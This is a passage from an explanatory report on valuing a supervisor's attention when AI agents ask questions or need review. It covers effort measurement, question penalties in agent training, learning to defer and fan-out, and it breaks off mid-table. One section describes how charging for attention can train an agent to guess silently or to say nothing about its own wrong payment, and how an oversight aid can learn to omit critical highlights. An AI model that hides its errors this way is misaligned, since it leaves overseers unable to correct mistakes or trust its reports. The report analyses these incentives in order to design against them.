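The ratings in the email experiment came from an adapted version of the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. It captures even strain that doesn't slow people down. But people fill it in after the task, and the scores have no natural unit, so a company can't tell from a rise in effort from 9.5 to 11.0 whether preventing it is worth 10 pence or £10.

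The ratings can also stop rising while a task is still getting harder. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, gave 25 young adults the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the one N places earlier. The average effort rating rose from 6.7 at the easiest level to 15.5 at level 4, then stayed at about 15.6 at levels 5 and 6, although accuracy kept falling. Either the scale had little room left or some people had stopped trying so hard.

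Sensors can track mental effort as it happens. Pupils widen as people hold more in mind, and the brain's electrical activity changes with mental load. But pupils also react to light, and stress or excitement can affect both signals, so a reading may not show whether a clerk is struggling with an invoice or annoyed by the message about it. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) tracked 40 office workers for two working weeks using body sensors, computer logs and daily surveys. The more time people spent on email, the more stressed they were and the less productive they felt. Combining measures captures both time and strain, but the direction of cause is unclear because stressful days may also produce more email.

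Another approach is to give people a second task and see how much worse they do it, on the assumption that the main task uses up the rest of their capacity. This works if people do both tasks at once. Anderson and colleagues point to experiments in which people completed an interrupting task faster than the same task on its own, apparently because they wanted to get back to what they had been doing. Someone supervising agents mostly switches between tasks, so a quick reply to an agent's question may be a sign of pressure rather than an easy question.

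Computer logs can also predict when people would call themselves busy. In Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody*, four Microsoft employees spent several weeks answering pop-up questions about whether they were busy. A program then learned to predict their answers from their calendars, their switches between windows and whether they were talking. Its predictions were right 70–87% of the time, depending on the person. But for someone who is busy 70% of the time, always guessing "busy" would also be right 70% of the time. The pop-ups were themselves interruptions, and the participants found them somewhat annoying.

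Counting an agent's questions is simpler, but a weak guide to how tiring a conversation is. Zhang and colleagues had two people compare 120 pairs of conversations between simulated customers and agents. When the number of questions differed, they judged the conversation with more questions to be more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. When the numbers were equal, the length of the questions predicted which conversation they found more tiring in only 57% of judgments, while how worthwhile the questions were predicted it in 74%. The judges only read the conversations and didn't take part in them, but the result suggests that a short, pointless question can be more tiring than a long, necessary one.

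### Turning effort into money

To compare effort with results, a company needs to put a price on effort. One method is to ask people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible had people watch videos of themselves at work, mark when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost, and give a dollar value to each level for each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or an on-screen alert. *Bayesphone* used the same method for calls during meetings. The alerting formulas can use these amounts directly. One BusyBody user, for example, chose $1 when busy and nothing when free. The weakness of this method is that nobody actually pays, so people lose nothing by answering carelessly.

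Cognitive effort discounting uses real choices instead. After practising the N-back, participants in Westbrook and colleagues' study chose between repeating a hard level for $2 and repeating the easiest level for less. The offer for the easy level started at $1. It rose to $1.50 if the person chose the hard level and fell to 50 cents if they chose the easy one. Each further change was half the size of the one before. After six choices, the easy offer was close to the amount at which the person had no preference, and the difference between that offer and $2 was the price of the extra effort. The researchers then picked one of the choices at random, and the person repeated the level they had chosen for the amount offered.

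Younger adults wanted an average of $1.02 more to do the 4-back instead of the 1-back, and 25 older adults wanted $1.60 more. All levels took the same time, so these amounts don't include payment for extra minutes. Lower accuracy didn't explain them either, since harder levels still lost value after the researchers adjusted for performance. A run took four or five minutes, so the younger group's premium was roughly 20 to 25 cents a minute. The measure also weakly predicted how much people said they enjoyed demanding thought in daily life, while their NASA-TLX ratings added no reliable information.

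An auction can show which parts of a task people dislike. In *Wagers for work*, Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024) asked 100 people to name a fair wage, from one to five points, before each round of a mental task. A computer then made a random offer. If the offer was higher than the wage, the person did the task for the full offer. Otherwise, they did an easier task for less. Asking for more than the task was worth to them could only lose them offers they would have liked, so they had reason to be honest. People asked for an average of 2.8 points for the 2-back and 2.4 for spotting the same letter three times in a row, although both tasks require people to remember two letters. The researchers concluded that people mind taking new information into memory and ignoring misleading matches more than they mind the amount they have to remember. If this carries over to office work, comparing two similar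 account numbers may take a clerk more effort than reading a longer but simpler message.

Wages give a minimum estimate of the value of time. An employer who pays a clerk £24 for an hour's work presumably expects at least £24 worth of work. The clerk's time can be worth less than that when they have nothing else to do, and far more at the end of the month, when only they can close the books.

Suppose the company wants to price the four-minute check of a supplier's new bank details. All the figures are invented.

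| Part of the cost | How the company estimates it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Pay and overheads of £24 an hour, or 40p a minute | £1.60 |
| Difficulty | The extra payment at which the clerk accepts the check instead of four minutes of filing | £1.20 |
| Interruption | What the clerk would give up to have the question wait for a break | £1.20 |
| Total | | £4.00 |

Dividing £4 by four minutes gives a λ of £1 a minute. The clerk's answer about interruptions should cover only annoyance and strain, because the four minutes already include the time to get back to work. If the clerk's pay already compensates for difficult checks, the company should leave out the second item too.

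The extra items can change whether the agent should ask. A wrong payment is £520 worse than a correct one, so if an invoice has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, asking about it is worth £2.60. An agent that counts only the £1.60 in wages would ask, but at the full price of £4 it should pay the invoice without asking.

Any price per minute is only an approximation, because people also care about how the minutes pass. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with a budget of $3 per puzzle. Each second cost one cent, and each move by an AI helper cost five. Some people pressed a button whenever they wanted help. Others chose in advance how long they could be idle before the helper stepped in. The two groups did about equally well, but people with the timer had a better opinion of the AI, even when they had little money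 left.

### Charging by the amount of information

Economists often price attention by how much a person learns instead of by time. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims modelled people as having a limited capacity to process information, which they use where it helps most. Later models often replace the limit with a price for each unit of information. The standard measure is mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty. If X is the true state of an invoice and Y is what the clerk concludes after looking at it,

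I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

where the sum covers every combination of true state and conclusion. The result is in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The clerk chooses how closely to look so as to maximise

expected utility − κ × I(X;Y),

where κ (kappa) is the price of one bit.

If an invoice has a 10% chance of being wrong, a perfect check provides 0.47 bits of information. A quick look that gives the right answer nine times out of ten, whether or not the invoice is wrong, provides only 0.21 bits and so takes less than half as much mental effort. The theory therefore treats attention as a matter of degree. It sensibly predicts that people will look more closely when more is at stake, and may not look at all when they are already nearly sure and a mistake would do little harm.

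The theory is poor at predicting what a check costs when the work is the same however likely an error is. If a perfect check of the invoice with a 10% chance of being wrong costs £4, then κ is about £8.50 a bit. A routine invoice with a 0.1% chance of being wrong has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so a perfect check of it should cost about 10 pence. Since the check is worth 52 pence, the theory implies that the clerk should check all 95 routine invoices in the example. But the clerk still has to read each one, which takes 380 minutes in total. The 10-pence figure makes sense only if the clerk can check many invoices at once, for example by comparing one total with the delivery records.

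Mutual information also does not reflect how similar the possibilities look. Noticing two swapped digits in an account number takes more care than noticing an entirely different number, but if both changes are equally likely, both checks provide the same number of bits. In the wage auction, people asked for more pay when they had to resist misleading matches, which is evidence that such differences matter. For a supervisor who reads one item at a time, minutes adjusted for difficulty are probably a better measure of effort than bits.

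### A price or a limit

Once a company has a measure of effort, it can either subtract λ times the effort from the results, or get the best results within a limit. The two approaches are closely related. Let R(A) be the best results the company can get with A minutes of attention, and let B be the limit. A standard method for problems with a limit is to maximise

R(A) − λ × (A − B).

Since λ × B is the same whatever the company does, this is equivalent to maximising R(A) − λ × A. The right λ is how much results would improve if the limit rose by one minute.

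Suppose the clerk's 100 invoices vary in how doubtful they are, and each takes four minutes to check. The figures are again invented.

| Number of invoices | Chance of being wrong | Value of each check | Value per minute | Total minutes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | £20.00 | £5.00 | 20 |
| 10 | 1% | £5.20 | £1.30 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.5% | £2.60 | £0.65 | 100 |
| 75 | 0.1% | £0.52 | £0.13 | 400 |

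If λ is £1 a minute, the clerk should check the first 15 invoices, which takes 60 minutes. A 60-minute limit leads to the same checks, so a manager who sets that limit implicitly values the clerk's attention at between £0.65 and £1.30 a minute. A 20-minute limit implies a value between £1.30 and £5 a minute.

A price on attention and a time limit lead to different decisions when the workload changes. If two banks merge and 50 invoices arrive with new account details, a clerk whose attention is priced at £1 a minute should check them all. A 60-minute limit leaves 35 unchecked, and each of those checks would have been worth £16 after subtracting the price of the clerk's attention. On a day with only routine invoices, the clerk spends an hour on checks worth 13 pence a minute, because the limit puts no price on attention until the hour is up. A price is the better choice unless the clerk can't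 put other work aside and really has only an hour.

Some limits also lead to choices that no price would produce. Suppose a five-minute check is worth £4 and a ten-minute check is worth £10. A five-minute limit makes the short check the best choice. But at any price per minute low enough to make the short check worthwhile, the long one is better.

Zhang and colleagues combine a limit on questions with a price on attention. In their customer-service tests, questions beyond the third earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. A limit of three therefore suits someone who would give up about two points or more to save a unit of attention. Limits of one to three questions kept most of the total reward, but this overstates how well the limits worked, because agents that asked nothing already did fairly well. Of the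 reward gained by asking, a limit of one question kept 49%, two kept 71% and three kept 80%.

The best limit depends on the agent too. When each unit of attention carried a three-point penalty, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a limit of two or three, and the other five did best with one.

People differ in λ partly because they have different uses for their time and partly because some mind effort more than others. In the discounting experiment, at least one person always chose the easier level and at least one always chose the harder. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that most people preferred an easy task, but some occasionally chose a difficult one, especially when it could earn them more. The effect of age is less certain than the $1.60 figure suggests. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, which pools earlier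 studies, found no significant overall effect of age on preferences about effort, though the few studies of mental effort suggest one. A default λ will therefore suit some supervisors badly, so it seems sensible to let them change it.

### Harm to other people

One objection to measuring results and effort on the same scale is that some results affect people outside the company. Suppose one of the company's suppliers delivers oxygen to patients at home, and a wrong payment could interrupt the deliveries. If its invoices have a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a check is worth £2.60 to the company and costs £4 in attention, so the agent pays without asking the clerk. This decision saves the clerk work but exposes the patients to a risk they weren't asked to accept. If the clerk is busy and λ rises, the risk to the patients rises too.

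The company could put a higher price on harm to patients, but it can also keep this harm out of the trade-off by adding a hard constraint:

maximise results − λ × attention, with the chance of harm to other people no higher than ε.

Here ε (epsilon) is a small probability. For example, the constraint might require the clerk always to check the oxygen supplier's invoices, however busy the day. For everything else, the agent weighs results against attention. This is the same approach as treating a lack of permission as an absolute bar to an action.

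A constraint still requires judgment, because somebody has to choose ε. Setting it to zero would forbid every payment, since none is completely certain. The choice implies a price, just as a limit on attention does. Preventing one wrong payment to the oxygen supplier takes 200 checks on average, which use £800 worth of attention and save the company £520. The rule therefore implies that protecting the patients from one such mistake is worth at least £280. But nobody has to say how much more it is worth, and the clerk's workload can't change the answer without anyone noticing.

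Constraints can also require more attention than is available. If 150 of these invoices arrived in one day, checking them would take ten hours. The company would have to find more people or delay some payments, and a delay could harm patients as well.

### Training agents to save attention

Developers can also train an agent to weigh how much of the supervisor's attention it uses. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, or reward. If the reward depends only on the next reply, a confident guess often scores higher than a question, because the question delays the answer.

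Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, then scored the conversation as

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

Tokens, the pieces of words that a language model works with, here measure how much the user has to read and write. Another language model rated engagement. Under this reward, a question can score well if it prevents many later corrections.

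On simulated maths problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 16.5% and cut the model's replies from 3,400 tokens per conversation to 2,370. The researchers then had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those with the trained model took 10.4% less time than those with the original model and were 17.6% more satisfied. They also took 15.6% less time than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions and often asked unnecessary ones.

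The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. The reward gives only limited protection against this. It treats every token as equally tiring, so a short question that takes an hour to answer incurs only a small penalty. The penalty is also capped at one, so once a conversation reaches that cap, further tokens add nothing to it.

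*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) penalised an agent's questions according to the work needed to answer them. The penalty was zero if the simulated user could answer from what they already had in mind, 0.1 if they had to think and still couldn't answer, and 0.5 if answering meant extra work such as reading code. If task success is worth 1, a question with the 0.5 penalty is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. The reward also included a small bonus for sessions with only easy questions, and a score for following the user's preferences about how to communicate.

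The table gives results for finding the parts of a program that need fixing, when the request was vague.

| Training | Task score | Sessions with low user effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Task success, preferences and user effort | 56.3 | 75.6% |

Penalising the agent for requiring effort from the simulated user greatly reduced that user's burden, with almost no loss in task score. The agent's questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session, but most of the added questions were easy. Without the penalty, the agent asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer.

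The results with real people were more mixed. Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers work with three agents on 100 tasks. The programmers gave the trained agent an average score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions, they thought the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions. But it asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, and some programmers complained that its questions were generic or that it repeated itself when they didn't have the answer. The simulated user was evidently an inaccurate model of what real people find hard.

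Other work from the same period also suggests that training can improve an agent's questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports higher task success with shorter conversations. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), a trained model settled at about two rounds of questions, while a version trained without part of the reward never reached a stable number.

Telling agents to ask more seems to help much less than training them. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), warning agents that customers' replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after such replies. But the warning raised an untrained model's success rate by only 1.9 percentage points and lowered a trained model's by 1.2, while training added 16.8 points.

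*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) found that, in training, agents learned what to ask more readily than when to stop asking.

### When silence scores better

A penalty on questions can teach an agent to guess without telling anyone. Suppose a developer trains the payments agent with a reward of 1 for a correct payment, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.1 for each question. The agent learns to ask only if an invoice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But a check costs £4 and a wrong payment costs £520 more than a correct one, so the agent should ask whenever that chance is above 0.8%. The penalty for a question is therefore 13 times too large compared with the penalty for an error. The agent would pay an invoice with a 5% chance of being wrong without asking, which saves £4 of the clerk's attention at an expected loss of £26.

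Once an agent has stopped asking questions, further training may not make it start again. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information it brings in. The paper notes that this reward has no effect on attempts in which the agent asks nothing, so it adds a separate bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous.

Charging for attention can also discourage an agent from reporting problems. Suppose the agent discovers that it has paid the wrong account, and the clerk will need 20 minutes to sort this out. If the reward subtracts £20 for the clerk's attention but doesn't count the £500 the company might recover, the agent scores better by saying nothing. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes a similar effect in a system that learns which information to highlight for a person supervising drones. If the penalty for a highlight is too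 high, or the system predicts that the person probably won't look, it learns to leave the highlight out. The person may then miss something critical, and nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

An evaluation that scores only the questions an agent asks can miss this, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how much agents failed to find out. In their shopping tasks, customers initially held back an average of 7.1 requirements, such as a size or a price limit, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them. The agent that reviewed its own questions did slightly worse than one with only a question limit, because it mistook options listed on product pages for requirements the customer had stated. When the researchers made it give a grounded reason for each question it blocked, it made up about half of the difference and its reward rose by 5.2 points on the three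 models they tested.

When Sun and colleagues evaluate an agent, they count a wrong answer to a vague request as high effort if the agent never asked a question, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake. The training penalties they list apply only to questions, however, so during training a silent wrong guess is penalised mainly through the lost task reward.

A developer can also exempt some messages from the charge. Zhang and colleagues don't charge for identity checks or for confirmations that the company's rules require. Exempting reports of mistakes would also remove the agent's incentive to hide them, though the agent might then learn to present ordinary questions as reports.

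## Dividing one person's attention among many tasks

Even if agents ask only worthwhile questions, together they can ask for more time than their supervisor has. If the supervisor has one hour and the agents' work would take three hours to check, some of it will go unchecked. To decide which part, the supervisor or the agents need to estimate how valuable each review would be.

### The value of a review

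The value of a review is

v = q × d × L,

where q is the chance that the work contains a fault, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L is the loss this averts. In the invented payments example, a wrong payment is £520 worse than a correct one. If an invoice has a 1% chance of being wrong and the clerk catches every fault, a check is worth 0.01 × 1 × 520 = £5.20. If the clerk catches only three faults in four, it is worth £3.90, which is less than the £4 of attention it takes.

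Sorting reviews only by the chance of error can put them in the wrong order. Checking a budget code with a 50% chance of being wrong is worth only £1 if a wrong code costs £2 to fix, while checking an invoice with a 0.5% chance of being wrong is worth £2.60. If a forged document is good enough to fool the clerk, d (the chance that the clerk catches the error) is close to zero, so the review is worth almost nothing, however large the payment.

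The formula compares reviewing the work with letting it go ahead unreviewed. It values checking an invoice with a 10% chance of being wrong at £52, but the check really adds only £20, because the agent would do better to leave that invoice unpaid than to pay it unchecked. The formula also leaves out correct work that the reviewer stops by mistake. These mistakes can make reviewing do more harm than good when the work is almost certainly right. If the clerk wrongly blocks 5% of correct £20 payments, checking a routine invoice loses about £1 and brings in only 52 pence.

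Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the supervision of agents as a problem of allocating limited attention, and suggests that future systems choose reviews by their expected benefit within the attention that remains, rather than by a risk threshold alone. One of the paper's experiments shows why this benefit may be hard to estimate. Language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer labelled 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. If people disagree as much, q and L depend on whose judgment a company adopts. The estimates are easier to make for invoices, because the company eventually learns which payments were wrong and can count them.

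### Choosing reviews within a time limit

When time is limited, a simple rule is to divide the value of each review by the minutes it takes, then do the reviews with the highest value per minute first until time runs out. As an example with invented figures, suppose the clerk has three reviews to choose from.

| Review | q | d | L | v | Minutes | v per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | 3% | 80% | £500 | £12 | 2 | £6 |
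| Contract | 20% | 50% | £200 | £20 | 10 | £2 |
| Refund | 10% | 90% | £100 | £9 | 3 | £3 |

With five minutes, the clerk checks the bank details and the refund. These two reviews are worth £21 together, and no other choice is worth more. The refund is the last review that fits and is worth £3 a minute, so the five-minute limit implies a price of attention (λ) of roughly £3 a minute. Any price between £2 and £3 would lead to the same choice.

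With 12 minutes, the rule does not give the best total. The clerk again checks the bank details and the refund, which leaves seven minutes, but checking the contract takes ten. The total is still £21, although checking the bank details and the contract would take exactly 12 minutes and be worth £32.

The rule fails because the clerk can't split a review. If seven minutes on the contract brought in seven-tenths of its value, the clerk could check the other two items, start on the contract and reach £35. But a partial review may miss a fault on the last page. Pricing attention by the minute wouldn't lead to the best choice either, because the refund is worth more per minute than the contract.

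This is the knapsack problem, named after the task of filling a bag with items of different sizes and values. A program can solve it exactly for a day's reviews by finding the best total value for one minute, then two, and so on up to the time limit, but this is seldom worth the trouble. The simple rule loses at most the value of the first review that doesn't fit, so it does well when there are many short reviews. It is least reliable when one or two long reviews would fill most of the time.

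The same rule applies when several agents need one person's attention. Suppose the clerk sets aside half an hour for a purchasing agent and half an hour for a payments agent. The last four-minute check for the purchasing agent is worth 50 pence a minute, while checking another invoice for the payments agent would be worth £3 a minute. Moving those four minutes to the payments agent gains £10. With a common λ, each agent requests a review only if it is worth more than λ a minute, so the clerk doesn't have to divide the time in advance and the agents don't need information about each other.

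A common λ also helps when requests arrive throughout the day. The clerk can't rank them all in advance, but can set λ to the value per minute of the last review that fitted into the hour on a typical day, and turn down any review worth less per minute than that. If the clerk has used up the hour by noon, λ was too low.

### Learning which cases to hand over

An agent that follows these rules has to estimate both how likely it is to be wrong and how likely a person is to do better. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on past decisions to judge which cases should go to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to a rule C. K. Chow published in 1970, under which a classifier declines to decide when its confidence is too low. The 99.2% threshold for paying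 an invoice without asking is an example of Chow's rule.

Chow's rule looks only at the machine's confidence. If *m* is the machine's chance of being right, *h* is the person's, L is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of handing over, then handing over is worthwhile when

(*h* − *m*) × L > *c*.

Suppose the machine has a 97% chance of being right about an invoice. If the clerk has a 99.5% chance, handing the invoice over is worth £13 and the machine should do it. If the clerk has only a 97.5% chance, handing it over is worth £2.60 and the machine should decide for itself, even though its confidence is the same in both cases. When the clerk catches a share *d* of the machine's faults and never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, *h* − *m* equals *q* × *d*, so handing over is worth the same as a review.

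Some methods train the classifier together with the part that chooses which cases go to a person, and don't penalise the classifier for mistakes on those cases. The classifier can then specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues think this is unsuitable for real workplaces. If half the staff were away one day, the classifier would have to decide cases it had never learned to handle.

If each case goes to the reviewer most likely to be right, an analyst who is better than everyone else at every case gets all of them. A fixed penalty for each use of the analyst's time would reduce the load, but a penalty set during training can't adjust to shifts and holidays. Alves and colleagues instead limit how many cases each reviewer gets in a batch, such as a day's work, and a manager can change the limits without retraining anything.

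Their system is called DeCCaF, short for deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework. A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent, and a second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. The second model needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case, which is often all that a company has. A solver then considers the whole batch and looks for the assignment with the highest value of

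Σ_i Σ_a P(correct | case i, decision-maker a) × A_ia,

where A_ia is 1 if decision-maker a gets case i and 0 otherwise. Every case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and every reviewer gets their set number of cases. When some errors cost more than others, both models give those cases more weight in training.

Considering the whole batch matters because a good reviewer's time is scarce. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more application and have these chances of judging each one correctly (the figures are invented).

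| | Application 1 | Application 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% |
| Ben | 90% | 60% |

A system that assigns the applications in order gives application 1 to Ana, who is slightly better at it than Ben, and leaves application 2 to Ben, who often gets it wrong. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.55, compared with 1.80 if they swap applications.

### DeCCaF's fraud-detection test

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier each handled about a tenth of the applications that a separate program flagged as suspicious. The analysts differed in skill, and their errors depended on the details of the application. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst.

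The researchers varied how readily the program flagged legitimate applications and how bad it was to reject an honest applicant compared with accepting a fraudster. In the main setting, a wrongful rejection counted 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications in that setting, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Who decides | 5% of legitimate applications flagged | 15% flagged |
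|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every application rejected | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Whoever seems best and still has time, case by case | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

The last three arrangements used the same number of human reviews, so DeCCaF improved the results without using more of the analysts' time. Across the six combinations of settings, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, and it was significantly better than the case-by-case method in five. In the sixth, where wrongful rejections had the lowest cost, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the tests, and its predictions of when an analyst would be right were no better than guesses. The case-by-case method also used a separate model for each analyst, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from considering the whole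 batch.

The test doesn't settle whether the reviews were worth the analysts' time, because the researchers fixed the human share at about nine-tenths, but it does allow a rough estimate. With 5% flagged, moving from the classifier alone to DeCCaF lowered the cost from 4.58 to 3.4 and took about 90 human reviews, so each review averted on average about 1.3% of the loss from one missed fraud. If a review uses £4 of attention, a missed fraud has to cost more than about £300 for the reviews to be worthwhile on average. Some of the 90 were surely worth much more than others, so a system that could also choose how many cases to hand over might do better.

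Unlike real analysts, the simulated ones never tired. Alves and colleagues also warn that a system like this could be unfair to the best analysts. It may give them the hardest cases, which would raise their error rates and make them look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh training data.

### Fan-out

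A supervisor decides on an invoice once, but an agent working on a long task needs the supervisor's attention repeatedly. Robotics researchers studied this problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. They called the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy "fan-out".

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps doing acceptable work while the operator ignores it. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Each robot takes up the fraction IE / (IE + NT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

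FO = (IE + NT) / IE = NT/IE + 1.

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, its fan-out, the number of such agents one person can supervise, is 20/4 + 1 = 6. The supervisor spends four minutes with each agent while the other five work, and returns to the first after 24 minutes.

A longer neglect time doesn't help if it takes too much effort to achieve. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that nothing is gained. Similarly, a coding agent that works for two hours from a specification that takes an hour to write has a fan-out of only 3.

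In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person could keep moving. They held competitions with cash prizes, in which eight people at a time each directed up to 18 simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. The table gives the average number of robots in motion.

| Type of robot | Mazes with more obstacles | Mazes with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
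| Bounces off and continues | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. Fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when people had to scroll a smaller screen to see the whole maze.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting the robots run unattended, but this overestimated how long people would leave them alone. Operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave short, safe goals to robots they didn't trust. The same probably applies to AI agents. An agent may be able to work for an hour, but if its supervisor checks on it every ten minutes, its effective neglect time is ten minutes.

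### Queues and switching

The fan-out of 6 assumes that the agents need help one after another, at regular intervals. In practice, two may stop at once, and one has to wait. The table shows what to expect if working and interaction times vary randomly, with exponential distributions averaging 20 and 4 minutes.

| Agents | Working, on average | Supervisor busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
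| 4 | 3.0 | 60% | 2.6 minutes |
| 6 | 4.0 | 81% | 5.7 minutes |
| 8 | 4.6 | 93% | 10.4 minutes |
| 10 | 4.9 | 98% | 16.7 minutes |

With six agents, only four are working on average, compared with five under the regular schedule. Yet the supervisor is idle 19% of the time, because sometimes no agent needs help. Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent and removes almost all of the supervisor's idle time.

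Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, this supervisor should have at most four agents.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula for fan-out:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1,

where IT is the interaction time and WT is the time a vehicle waits before the operator attends to it. Some of this is time in a queue. The rest is time during which the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, for example because a vehicle is slowly drifting off course. If an agent works for 20 minutes, waits two minutes in a queue and four more because nobody has noticed it, and then needs four minutes of attention, its fan-out falls from 6 to 3. Waiting doesn't take up the operator's time, but the vehicle does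 poor work or none in the meantime, so the formula treats the two alike.

Cummings and Mitchell applied their formula to a simulation in which an operator supervised four highly autonomous drones on a mission against air defences. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what the drones were doing. In a version where the operator handled only exceptions, there should have been little queueing, but predicted capacity still fell by 36%. The formula gives an upper limit and isn't meant to forecast how many drones a particular person could manage.

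Switching between agents also makes each interaction longer. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. They think understanding the situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. If each agent beyond the first adds 0.4 minutes to every interaction, an interaction takes 5.6 minutes when there are five agents. The formula then gives a fan-out of 20/5.6 + 1 = 4.6, so five agents are already too many.

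Software can choose which robot the operator should help next. Going through the robots in turn wastes attention on those that don't need it. Picking the robot that has made the least progress may keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel, when the best decision is to abandon it. Ranking robots by the value gained per minute of attention would avoid this, since attention can't fix the wheel. Olsen and Goodrich add that when software chooses, the operator may need longer to understand the situation, because they don't know why the software picked that robot.

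Olsen and Wood found some evidence that managing more robots makes each interaction harder. In a further competition, they varied the speed of the robots that bounced off obstacles. People could leave slower robots alone for longer because they took longer to reach an obstacle. Between the highest speed and the lowest, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, and calculated interaction effort rose from 2.5 to 3.5 in the study's units. But the fastest robots moved five times as quickly as the slowest, so they probably covered more ground in total even though fewer were moving at once. People can therefore get less work done at a higher fan-out.

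The number of agents a supervisor should run also depends on the value of the agents' work, so a fan-out of 6 doesn't mean that six is the right number. In the example, an hour of an agent's work always requires three four-minute interactions, or 12 minutes of attention. If λ is £1 a minute, that attention costs £12. If an hour of the agent's work is worth £10, the supervisor shouldn't run even one. If it's worth £30, each additional agent is worthwhile until queues and switching use up the gain.

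### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents had changed work inside the company. According to the study, human attention has become the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Its data, as listed in 华尔街见闻's Chinese news article *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, were employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews.

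Agents began working more hours than employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, not counting fully autonomous agents. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. These ratios don't measure fan-out, because an agent can keep running while its supervisor is in a meeting or has gone home.

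Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person's input.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) gives the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

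| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
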